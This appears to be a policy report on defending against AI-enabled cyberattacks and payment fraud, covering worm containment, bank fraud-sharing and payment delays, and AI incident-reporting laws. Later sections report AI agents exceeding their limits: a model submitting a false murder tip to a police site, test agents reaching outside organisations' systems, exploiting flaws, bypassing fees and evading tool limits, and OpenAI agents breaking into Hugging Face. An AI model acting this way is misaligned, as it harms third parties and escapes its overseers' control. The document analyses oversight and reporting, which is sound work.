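Some local defenses suit small organizations well because they need little attention once set up. IT-ISAC reports that in July 2026, hackers aligned with Iran attacked water utilities in at least seven US states through controllers open to the internet, changing the passwords and locking the operators out. A small utility with no security staff can block that route by disconnecting such a controller from the public internet, without needing a feed of the attackers' addresses. Other defenses are harder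 for small organizations to get. When Microsoft began turning on Credential Guard by default in 2022, it did so only for the enterprise and education editions of Windows, not the Pro edition that many small firms buy.

Small organizations might still benefit if enough others protect themselves, just as vaccinating most people protects those who can't have the vaccine. For worms this can work. Let R be the number of machines that one infected machine infects before someone cleans it, when nobody has any protection. If contacts are random, the worm stops growing once the protected share of machines exceeds

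1 − 1/R

In July 2001, each machine infected with Code Red infected about 1.8 others an hour. If owners had cleaned infected machines within an hour, each would have infected 1.8 others in total (an R of 1.8), and protecting 44 percent of machines would have been enough to stop the worm. If cleaning took a day, R would have been 43, and 98 percent of machines would have needed protection. Owners had fixed slightly more than half by August, too few to stop the second wave. The 10 million patched PHP services are about 24 percent of the total, which would stop only a worm with an R below about 1.3.

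Criminals who choose their targets behave differently. Hutchins writes that when a company closes most of the paths, most attackers give up and move on to another company. That helps the first company, but the next target is likely to be an organization that could not afford the same measures.

If enough companies were hard to attack, attacks might stop being profitable, but cheap AI agents make that less likely. Suppose a successful attack earns $100,000. A crew that spends $10,000 on each attempt has to succeed more than once in ten attempts to make money. An agent that costs $168 per attempt, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test, only has to succeed about once in 600. Even if 99 percent of companies were impossible to break into, attacking all of them would be profitable. Criminals do not yet have a model that good without its safeguards, so the calculation describes where costs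 are heading more than current attacks.

The open letter asks governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to capable defensive AI. Some signatories sell such AI, but the organizations they name are plainly among those with the least help. Many small firms can also get protection from a supplier that already runs their systems. A web host that updates PHP on its own servers protects every shop whose site runs there, including shops that have never heard of the flaw. The host can't easily do this for the oldest sites, because PHP 8.1 and earlier get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, and moving a site to a newer version may break it.

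## Payment fraud, where the money moves in seconds

No software patch can stop a criminal from persuading someone to send them money. Banks call this authorized push payment fraud, because the victim makes the payment personally. UK victims lost £576.4 million to it in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. The money arrives within seconds, before a person could read a warning and act on it. Banks therefore feed shared data into software that decides whether to let a payment through.

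### Bulletins and lookups

An ISAC alert goes to every member, and each one has to read it and search its own records. In a fraud consortium, the sending bank's software can instead look up the receiving account in a shared database before it releases a payment. The result raises or lowers the payment's risk score, and the bank has already decided what to do at each score. This cuts the time to distribute a warning, decide what to do and act to a fraction of a second, and nobody has to read about accounts that the bank's customers never pay.

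The lookup does not speed up noticing, reporting or checking the fraud. If a criminal's account receives its first stolen payment at ten in the morning and the victim calls the bank that evening, a lookup at noon finds no fraud reports against the account.

Software detects fraud better when a thief makes the payment than when a scammed customer does. In 2025, UK banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal by making payments themselves, or £1.68 billion in all. A thief often uses an unfamiliar device or spends in an unusual way. In a scam, the real customer logs in from their usual phone with the right password, and the receiving account may be the only thing that looks wrong.

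People can still help if they act before the money leaves. Under a UK scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police while the customer is at the counter. They made 12,034 calls in 2025 and prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 a call. UK Finance's members also shared more than 929,000 intelligence records that year, and UK Finance credits these with savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. Comparing savings per call and per record is crude because sending a record costs far less than a police visit, but the police calls also saved 12 times as much in total.

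### One payment, from the call to the cash

The following case is invented, and the times are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | What could stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A retired teacher gets a call in what sounds like a grandson's voice. The caller has been arrested and needs £6,000 for a lawyer. | A signal from the phone network |
| 10:25 | The teacher enters a new payee and sends the money. | A payee-name check, a shared score or a delay |
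| Seconds later | The money reaches a mule, a person whose account receives stolen money and passes it on. | A hold by the receiving bank |
| 10:31 | The mule splits the money among three accounts at other banks. | Scores and holds at those banks |
| 10:50 | The gang withdraws cash, buys cryptocurrency and wires the rest abroad. | Very little |
| 16:25 | The teacher reaches the real grandson and calls the bank. | A recall, if any money is left |

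A payee-name check, which British banks call Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the customer types with the name on the account. It helps when a criminal diverts a genuine payment, for example by posing as a home buyer's solicitor with new bank details. Scams of this type made up over half of UK losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Warnings and advertising campaigns probably also contributed to this drop in share.

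The check would not protect the teacher, because the caller can give the mule's real name and say the mule is the lawyer's assistant. Fake investments and online sellers work in much the same way, because the victim intends to pay the person who receives the money. Losses to scams in which the victim pays the intended person rose 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million.

Phone networks can add evidence that banks lack. In a UK project called Scams Signal, mobile networks send signals to banks in real time. A useful signal would be a long call that continues while the customer sets up a large payment.

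By the time of the recall, criminals have had the money for six hours. UK banks share a platform that lets the victim's bank open a case and immediately alert the receiving bank, but the alert often arrives too late. Sending banks and payment firms recovered only 16 percent of the value of claims that qualified for a refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

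### The FBI's recovery team

The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to ask banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team took on 3,900 cases in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and it froze $679 million, or 58 percent, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). If the money has moved on, the team tries to freeze it in the next account.

The FBI's much higher rate is not directly comparable with the UK's 16 percent because the two cover different cases. The average FBI case involved about $298,000, and the team handled fewer than one in 250 of the complaints the FBI received that year. The UK figure covers both large and small claims. Frozen money also has not yet been returned to the victim. In total, the team froze a sum equal to about 3 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which a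 bank cannot recall once it has been sent.

A freeze can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after an email that seemed to come from a title company, and the team had the account frozen. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which already knew about the first fraud, asked the Oregon bank to check the payment, and the Oregon bank recalled it. A consortium lookup automates this kind of check and might have stopped the second payment before it left.

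The FBI has more time to intervene in scams that take months. Victims of fake cryptocurrency investments usually pay repeatedly, so a warning after the third payment can prevent further losses. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI contacted 3,780 such victims in 2025, 78 percent of whom did not know they were victims. It estimates this saved them $226 million, though nobody can know how much more they would have sent.

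### Making both banks pay

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The UK is the only country with such a requirement, according to Seers (2026), a Reuters reporter. Before the rule, a bank that held a mule's account usually lost nothing when stolen money passed through the account, so it had less reason to look for mules.

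Frontier Economics found that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, was about 21 percent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52 and 94 percent. The five that had received the least cut it by 23 percent at most. This is consistent with the rule having caused the fall, although the worst firms also had the most room to improve. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison.

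UK Finance, by contrast, reported a 19 percent rise in losses for 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it on the day of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. Because of the same delay, Frontier Economics cannot yet tell whether investment scams have fallen.

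Banks had refunded £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88 percent of the losses the rule covers (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). They rejected only 3 percent of claims for customer carelessness. But the banks pay for the refunds, and the gang usually keeps the stolen money. The regulator plans to consult formally on the rule in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

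### Singapore's police and banks

Singapore gives the police a central role in working with banks to stop scams. In May and June 2026, its Anti-Scam Centre and five banks used software to automate routine steps in finding likely victims. Officers and bank staff then sent more than 3,800 text messages to over 3,300 customers, according to Fintech News Singapore (2026). The operation stopped more than 600 scam attempts and averted over S$38 million in potential losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026).

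That is about S$63,000 per attempt, while the median loss in Singapore was S$1,350 in the first half of the year. The operation may have concentrated on the largest scams, or the police may have estimated the potential losses generously. Singapore's scam losses fell about 18 percent in 2025, to S$913.1 million. They fell another 17.9 percent in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. The decline began before the operation, so other measures must have contributed.

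Six large banks use COSMIC, a platform that Singapore's central bank opened on 1 April 2024, to request and share information about suspicious customers. It covers shell companies, fraudulent trade finance and the funding of weapons programs, but does not check scam payments as they happen. The central bank says the banks have filed more reports of suspicious transactions and closed a significant number of accounts because of it, as Fintech News Singapore reported, but has given no numbers. The central bank plans to add more banks and more types of crime over the next two years.

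### What AI changes

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 report. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of all reported losses.

| Type of scam | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
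| Romance and fake emergencies | $19 million | $929 million |

The real figures are probably higher, as the FBI suggested, because victims may not know they were talking to a machine. But a mention of AI doesn't prove the scam would have failed without it.

Cloned voices account for little of the measured loss, though they get much of the attention. Victims who mentioned AI lost just over $5 million to calls like the one to the teacher. Most of the money went to fake investments, where AI lets one gang hold thousands of conversations at once. Each is worded differently, so filters that look for repeated text will miss many of them. Every victim still has to send the money somewhere, so the receiving account is a useful indicator even when the messages have nothing in common.

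Gangs can weaken that indicator by opening new accounts faster than victims report the old ones. In UK Finance's report, Jonathan Frost and Kamlesh Harry describe criminals who use deepfakes and invented identities to get past a bank's checks on new customers. They write on behalf of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection. A new account has no history, so a shared score reveals little about it. Figures from elsewhere give some idea of the volume automation allows. Microsoft blocks about 1.6 million fake or automated sign-ups to its services every hour, according to Peter Swire's *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*.

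National totals do not show that AI is driving losses up everywhere. Reported losses rose 26 percent in the United States in 2025 but fell in Singapore, where criminals can use the same AI tools.

### Who shares, and where the fraud goes

A consortium works better the more banks it covers, but several obstacles keep banks from pooling data. Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, cites a 2026 report from the Bank for International Settlements that found differing privacy laws make it hard for defenders to share data across borders. Frontier Economics found that real-time sharing is limited among British firms. Sharing is worthwhile only once most firms take part, small firms face high costs for a modest benefit, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

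Privacy rules can also slow sharing that the law allows. Banks may use COSMIC to share information only about customers who show several warning signs and pass set thresholds, according to *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* by Rahmat Lim & Partners. This protects ordinary customers, but someone who became a mule that day would probably not meet these conditions in time.

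A shared record can also harm an innocent person. The owner of the account that received the Missouri and Oregon payments was also a scam victim, and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Freezing the account was right, but if a consortium lists such people as fraudsters, they could be unable to open an account at any member bank.

Criminals also move to where the controls are weakest. In 2024 one group of firms handled 10 percent of consumer Faster Payments but 48 percent of the fraudulent ones, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). The UK's refund rule excludes payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses to scams using international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The crypto losses were already growing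 before the rule, so the rule explains only part of their increase.

This movement could cancel most of the benefit. Banks spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on the extra controls and paperwork. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, Frontier Economics puts the rule's net effect between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. This estimate excludes the distress victims avoided and any growth in fraud the rule prevented.

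### Slowing the payment down

Banks can also delay payments so that a slow warning has time to arrive. Suppose the mule in the teacher's case receives a payment from a new victim every 20 minutes, and the teacher, who paid first, reports the scam six hours later. Even if every bank learns about the account at that moment, 18 payments have already gone through, and a faster lookup would not have stopped any of them.

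Now suppose that banks hold each payment to an unfamiliar account for four hours. When the teacher reports the scam, the payments from the last four hours are still waiting, so only about six get through. In general,

payments lost ≈ payments per hour × (hours until the first report − hours of delay)

Delaying transfers by an hour saves as much money as getting a fraud report an hour sooner. With a six-hour delay, the gang gets nothing. AI may let the gang call a thousand people at once, but that doesn't shorten the delay.

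The delay and the shared data work best together. Sharing lets one victim's quick report protect others who would not have noticed the scam before their own payments went through. The gang can respond by using each account for only an hour. A four-hour delay would then release every payment before the teacher called, so the delay has to last about as long as the first report takes to arrive. No bank could hold a payment for the 18 months that an investment scam may take to surface.

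The UK gave banks a limited power of this kind on 30 October 2024. Previously, a bank could warn its customer but generally had to carry out a valid order (Evans and Patel, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, 2024). It may now delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline. To do so, it must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the next business day, to suspect fraud, and must need the time to make inquiries (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). Staff can use the time to talk to the customer, which some firms described to Frontier Economics as "breaking the spell".

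Nobody has published a measure of how much money the power saves. Frontier Economics left it out of its evaluation. The Regulatory Policy Committee officially reviewed the government's case for the law in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment* (2024) and said the plan for monitoring its effects could be stronger.

Payment delays mainly affect honest customers, because scams take only about £116 of every £1 million that people send through Faster Payments. If a bank held the riskiest 1 percent of the money and caught half of all fraud by value, it would still delay about £170 of genuine payments for every £1 of fraud it caught. That may be acceptable, because a day's wait usually harms a customer much less than a theft, and the decision rule for false alarms then favors acting on weak evidence. But a delay can do serious harm, for example if a house purchase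 fails because the deposit arrived late. Frontier Economics found more friction for customers who send money abroad or to crypto exchanges, and for some who seem vulnerable, but little evidence of wider harm so far.

A deliberate delay can also help outside banking, wherever an action can wait. Programmers were warning one another about the Shai-Hulud worm a day after the first infected software package appeared. A company that installed only versions at least three days old would have heard the warning before installing an infected one, provided that someone else had examined the new version. The same rule would delay urgent patches for security flaws, which attackers now often exploit within 48 hours. The company would need an exception for patches, which would give attackers a reason to disguise their packages as patches.

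## What the rules for reporting AI incidents can and cannot do

Lawmakers have mostly set deadlines for reporting AI failures and misuse, rather than slowing the activity itself, as a bank does when it holds a payment for four hours so that a victim's report has time to arrive. California, New York and the European Union each require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government office, within periods that range from 24 hours to 15 days.

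### What counts as an incident

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

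Article 73 of the act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The high-risk list includes software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for these reports for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

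California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, which brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, which the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York text lists four critical safety incidents:

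- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

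A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. An email worm that spread between AI assistants would count as a catastrophe only after it had done a billion dollars of damage or seriously hurt more than fifty people, and by then a warning would be late. The American laws also depend on the developer learning of the incident. If criminals run an open model on their own computers, its developer may never hear of the attack.

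The EU's threshold is lower but vaguer. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that it is hard to judge consistently whether an incident is serious, so two companies may decide differently about the same event.

### The deadlines

| Time limit | Rule | Incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | SB 53, RAISE Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An authority that can act, such as the police |
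| 2 days | Article 73, Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities (Article 73) or the AI Office (code) |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act | Other critical safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| 5 days | Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office |
| 10 days | Article 73, Code of Practice | A death | National authorities or the AI Office |
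| 15 days | Article 73, Code of Practice | Other serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office |
| 15 days | SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services |

*Article 73 also sets the two-day limit for widespread infringements of EU law.*

Like the cyber deadlines, the deadlines in all of these rules start when the company learns of the incident. New York leaves the least room for delay, giving developers 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if they have not finished investigating. California allows 15 days from discovery (Mayer Brown, 2025).

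Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the deadlines for those. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), a regulation amending the AI Act moved the main deadline for the high-risk list to 2 December 2027 and the deadline for a second group of systems to August 2028. Article 73 therefore probably binds few companies before December 2027. The Commission also missed the act's 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on these reports, and published a draft that September.

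Some sectors will hardly use Article 73 even after 2027. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives critical infrastructure under NIS2 as an example. In that case the exemption does not delay the first report, because the first NIS2 deadline is shorter than any in Article 73.

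### Measured against an attack

The shortest deadline for reporting an AI incident is 24 hours, while defenders had at most two hours to contain the simulated Code Red. A 72-hour report would also come too late for most of the attacks CrowdStrike observed on newly published flaws.

The deadlines could help against an attacker who targets companies one after another, like the criminal in the earlier example whose AI agent attacks thirty companies at 15.4 hours each. If, generously, the agent's developer notices the first attack as it starts and every other company hears as soon as the developer reports it, a report filed at a 24-hour deadline would warn 28 companies before the agent started on them. A 72-hour deadline would leave time to warn 25, and a 15-day deadline six. If thirty copies of the agent worked at the same time, all the attacks would be over before even the 24-hour report was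 due.

This example would not have to be reported in California or New York unless the damage exceeded $1 billion or people were hurt. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 probably would not have had to be reported either, though Anthropic notified the victims anyway.

### Who else hears about it

Every figure in the last example assumes that somebody passes the report on. The laws leave that largely to the discretion of officials.

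In the EU, a national authority that receives a report must notify the Commission immediately and has seven days to take measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them. The article does not require anyone to warn other companies that run similar systems. If a provider reported an incident 15 days after learning of it and the authority then used its full seven days, the authority would act 22 days after the provider learned of the incident.

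Article 20 of the AI Act comes closer to a real warning. A provider that finds that its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, disable or recall it and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organizations that use it. Customers of the same product would hear about the problem, but not customers of a rival product with the same weakness. The EU has postponed this duty, along with others.

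California's law lets officials share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's office may send reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Neither law sets a time limit for passing a report on or requires the office to warn a company or the public. The 24-hour rule is more useful here because the developer must report to an authority suited to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency, which can act to protect the people in danger.

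Outsiders cannot easily see the reports because California and New York exempt them from public records requests. California will publish anonymized summaries once a year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York will do so from 2028, so an incident that a developer reports there in January 2027 will take at least a year to appear. The secrecy keeps unfixed weaknesses from attackers, as a TLP:RED mark does, but TLP:RED reports usually go to companies that need them.

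Even if a report were passed on, it might not help the recipient much. New York's and California's forms both ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither asks for an indicator, so the recipient would have nothing to search for or block.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips to the Philadelphia police. It filled in the tip form as if it might know something about an unsolved murder listed there, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

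The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police center that vets tips. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, then stopped the test and added a validation step for future tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its own account two days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

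None of the rules above seems to have required Anthropic to report the incident to anyone. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and this was an internal test of a general-purpose model that reached an American website. The incident caused none of the serious harms that the Code of Practice covers. It also caused no death or injury that would have to be reported under California's law, and that law's deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas this one misled the police. Haiku 4.5 may also be too small to count as a frontier model under that law. New York's law, which uses much the same definition, was not yet in force.

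If the laws had covered the incident, California's 15-day deadline would have changed nothing, because Anthropic took nine days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have cut six days from a total of 81, and a 24-hour deadline would have cut eight. The report would have gone to an office in California or New York, which could have passed it to Philadelphia or kept it.

No reporting deadline can shorten the other 72 days, which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. A check on the test itself would have helped, such as software that stops an agent before it submits a form on a live site, or at least flags the submission to a person the same day. Anthropic has since gone further and switched off internet access for all internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behavior. A spam filter protected the police without anyone having to warn them.

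The Philadelphia tip was one of several cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or a fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

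That is a reasonable way to protect the victims, but it gives everyone else little they can use. A city with a similar tip line learns that AI agents sometimes submit forms, but it cannot check its own records for submissions from the same test.

### Incidents nobody had noticed

More serious cases took even longer to find. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three outside organizations' systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for the evaluation group METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

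That incident went undiscovered for seven months, about 14 times California's deadline. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search harder, and may even reward one that doesn't look. Lawmakers could instead require developers to review their records on a schedule, so that a company could not take seven months to learn what its own model had done. These reviews would use a lot of computing power and would still take days or weeks.

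### The Commission's questions

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, without waiting for a reporting duty, after agents from both companies got into outside organizations' systems. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

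Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act exempts research and testing done before a model is on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. When an agent gets onto the internet by mistake, it is unclear whether the exemption applies, because the company meant to run a closed test but the agent acted on real systems.

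On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations in December, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than four months had passed since Anthropic's disclosure in July. That is too slow to protect another victim, but the questions were never meant to do that. They may show whether the companies took reasonable precautions, which a regulator needs complete answers to judge.

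### Public databases

Voluntary databases cover many incidents that fall below the legal thresholds. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, has gathered cases since 2020, mostly from news stories. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find and sort news reports. The European Commission wants its own reporting to fit with that monitor and with the OECD's common reporting framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

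A database built from news reports can list an incident only after it becomes public. The Philadelphia tip became public on 9 October, 83 days after the model sent it. Still, a company that plans to run agents on random websites can use such a database to look up what happened to others who tried. Researchers can also use it to count how often a type of failure recurs, which may be difficult with the states' anonymized summaries.

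MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs attack methods, opened a more private channel in 2024. Organizations can send MITRE reports of AI systems being attacked or failing. It removes identifying details and shares the reports with a trusted group of other organizations at risk, as an ISAC does, but reporting is voluntary.

### Early notices and full reports

The case for slow reports is that investigators often get the first version wrong. For its July disclosure, for example, Anthropic used a quicker search to publish sooner and missed an incident. The fuller account came 41 days later. If regulators act on the first version, they may punish the wrong thing or overlook the cause. Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

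The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two main aims for the reports: an early warning system and clear accountability for providers. The warning is meant for authorities, who can spot a harmful pattern across many reports. A fifteen-day deadline may be short enough for them to learn that the same hiring software has rejected disabled applicants in four countries. Supporters of SB 53 argued that governments need to step in before an incident grows into a catastrophe (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). The 24-hour rule suits that aim better than the fifteen-day deadline, which suits it poorly.

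Critics of slow reporting want a short first notice, protection for whoever sends it, and a way to reach the people at risk. Some rules already allow a quick report followed by a fuller one. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report and finish it later, and New York lets a developer amend its report. Companies that sign the Code of Practice send an initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In each case the quick report and the full one go to the same authority. Sending them to different recipients would let a company give other organizations a few facts within hours and leave the explanation for the regulator.

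*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Outside researchers would file standardized reports, companies would promise not to sue people who follow the rules, and a shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Sharing the reports matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. The proposal covers flaws that researchers find, so it would need to be extended to incidents that companies discover in their own systems.

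Near misses call for a different kind of protection, because a company that has caused no harm has little reason to embarrass itself. The best-known model is in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of unsafe situations from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976 through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and adds the reports to a public database. If a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA also alerts the people who can fix it. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

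AI companies might answer that there would be too many near misses to report. In Anthropic's scan, 9.2 million transcripts needed a second look, and four incidents turned out to be serious. A workable rule would have to cover only a few types of incident, such as any case in which an agent acted on an outside system without permission. That would have covered both the security tests and the Philadelphia case. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would cover near misses, but membership would be voluntary.

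If a prompt notice shielded the sender from penalties, the Philadelphia police might have heard sooner but had less recourse afterwards. Lawmakers could limit the shield to the notice itself, so that a regulator could not use it as evidence but could still investigate the incident. Companies might then put as little as possible in the notice, but in this case the name of the site and the date would have been enough. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the site's records.

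## Fast channels between AI developers

The Philadelphia police depended on Anthropic to tell them about the false tip, but Anthropic could have stopped the model at any moment without telling anyone. Developers can also stop the model this way in most attacks that use a hosted model. Customers use a hosted model over the internet, while it runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Every instruction and answer passes through those computers, so a developer that notices an attack can act within minutes.

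### What a developer can switch off

A developer can suspend the attacker's account, which affects one customer. It can update its filters, the software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, though a badly written filter will also block harmless requests. It can also withdraw a tool, such as web browsing, or replace a model with an earlier version. These last two steps work even against an attack from thousands of accounts, but they interrupt every business that relies on the tool or model. Under the decision rule for false alarms, a developer can pause one account on fairly weak evidence. Withdrawing a popular model by mistake could do as much harm as CrowdStrike's faulty update, so a person should probably approve the withdrawal first.

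OpenAI withdrew a model in July 2026 after its agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, according to Fortune (2026). The model was an internal prototype, so no customer lost a service.

In the Code Red simulation, filters at the 40 largest Internet providers contained the worm far better than filters at three quarters of customer networks. This suggests that a few AI developers could contain an attack on their models better than thousands of customers who each defend their own agents. But this is an inference from a simulated worm that providers filtered by looking for one fixed pattern. An attacker can reword a malicious instruction for every AI system that receives it, although a developer's software can also judge what an instruction means, which an Internet provider's filter cannot do.

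A developer may also be able to identify the attacker. According to a letter from senators that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published in November, major US banks have found unauthorized AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes cannot tell whether the customer or a criminal sent them. The company that hosts an agent's model, however, can see which account runs the agent and what instructions it received.

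None of this works for a model with downloadable weights. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see requests, close accounts or update filters. The NCSC has found that many attackers already use cheap open models. In the simulation, a fast enough worm kept growing over the 1 percent of routes that the largest providers did not carry. Agents on open models could keep an attack going in the same way.

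### Two companies, one incident

OpenAI's agents got out of an internal security test and reached some data sets and credentials (passwords and digital keys) belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for others to download. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with hosted models, including Anthropic's Opus. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model and stopped the agents two days after noticing them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Open models help defenders too, because no outside company can withdraw them in an emergency.

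Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigation had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

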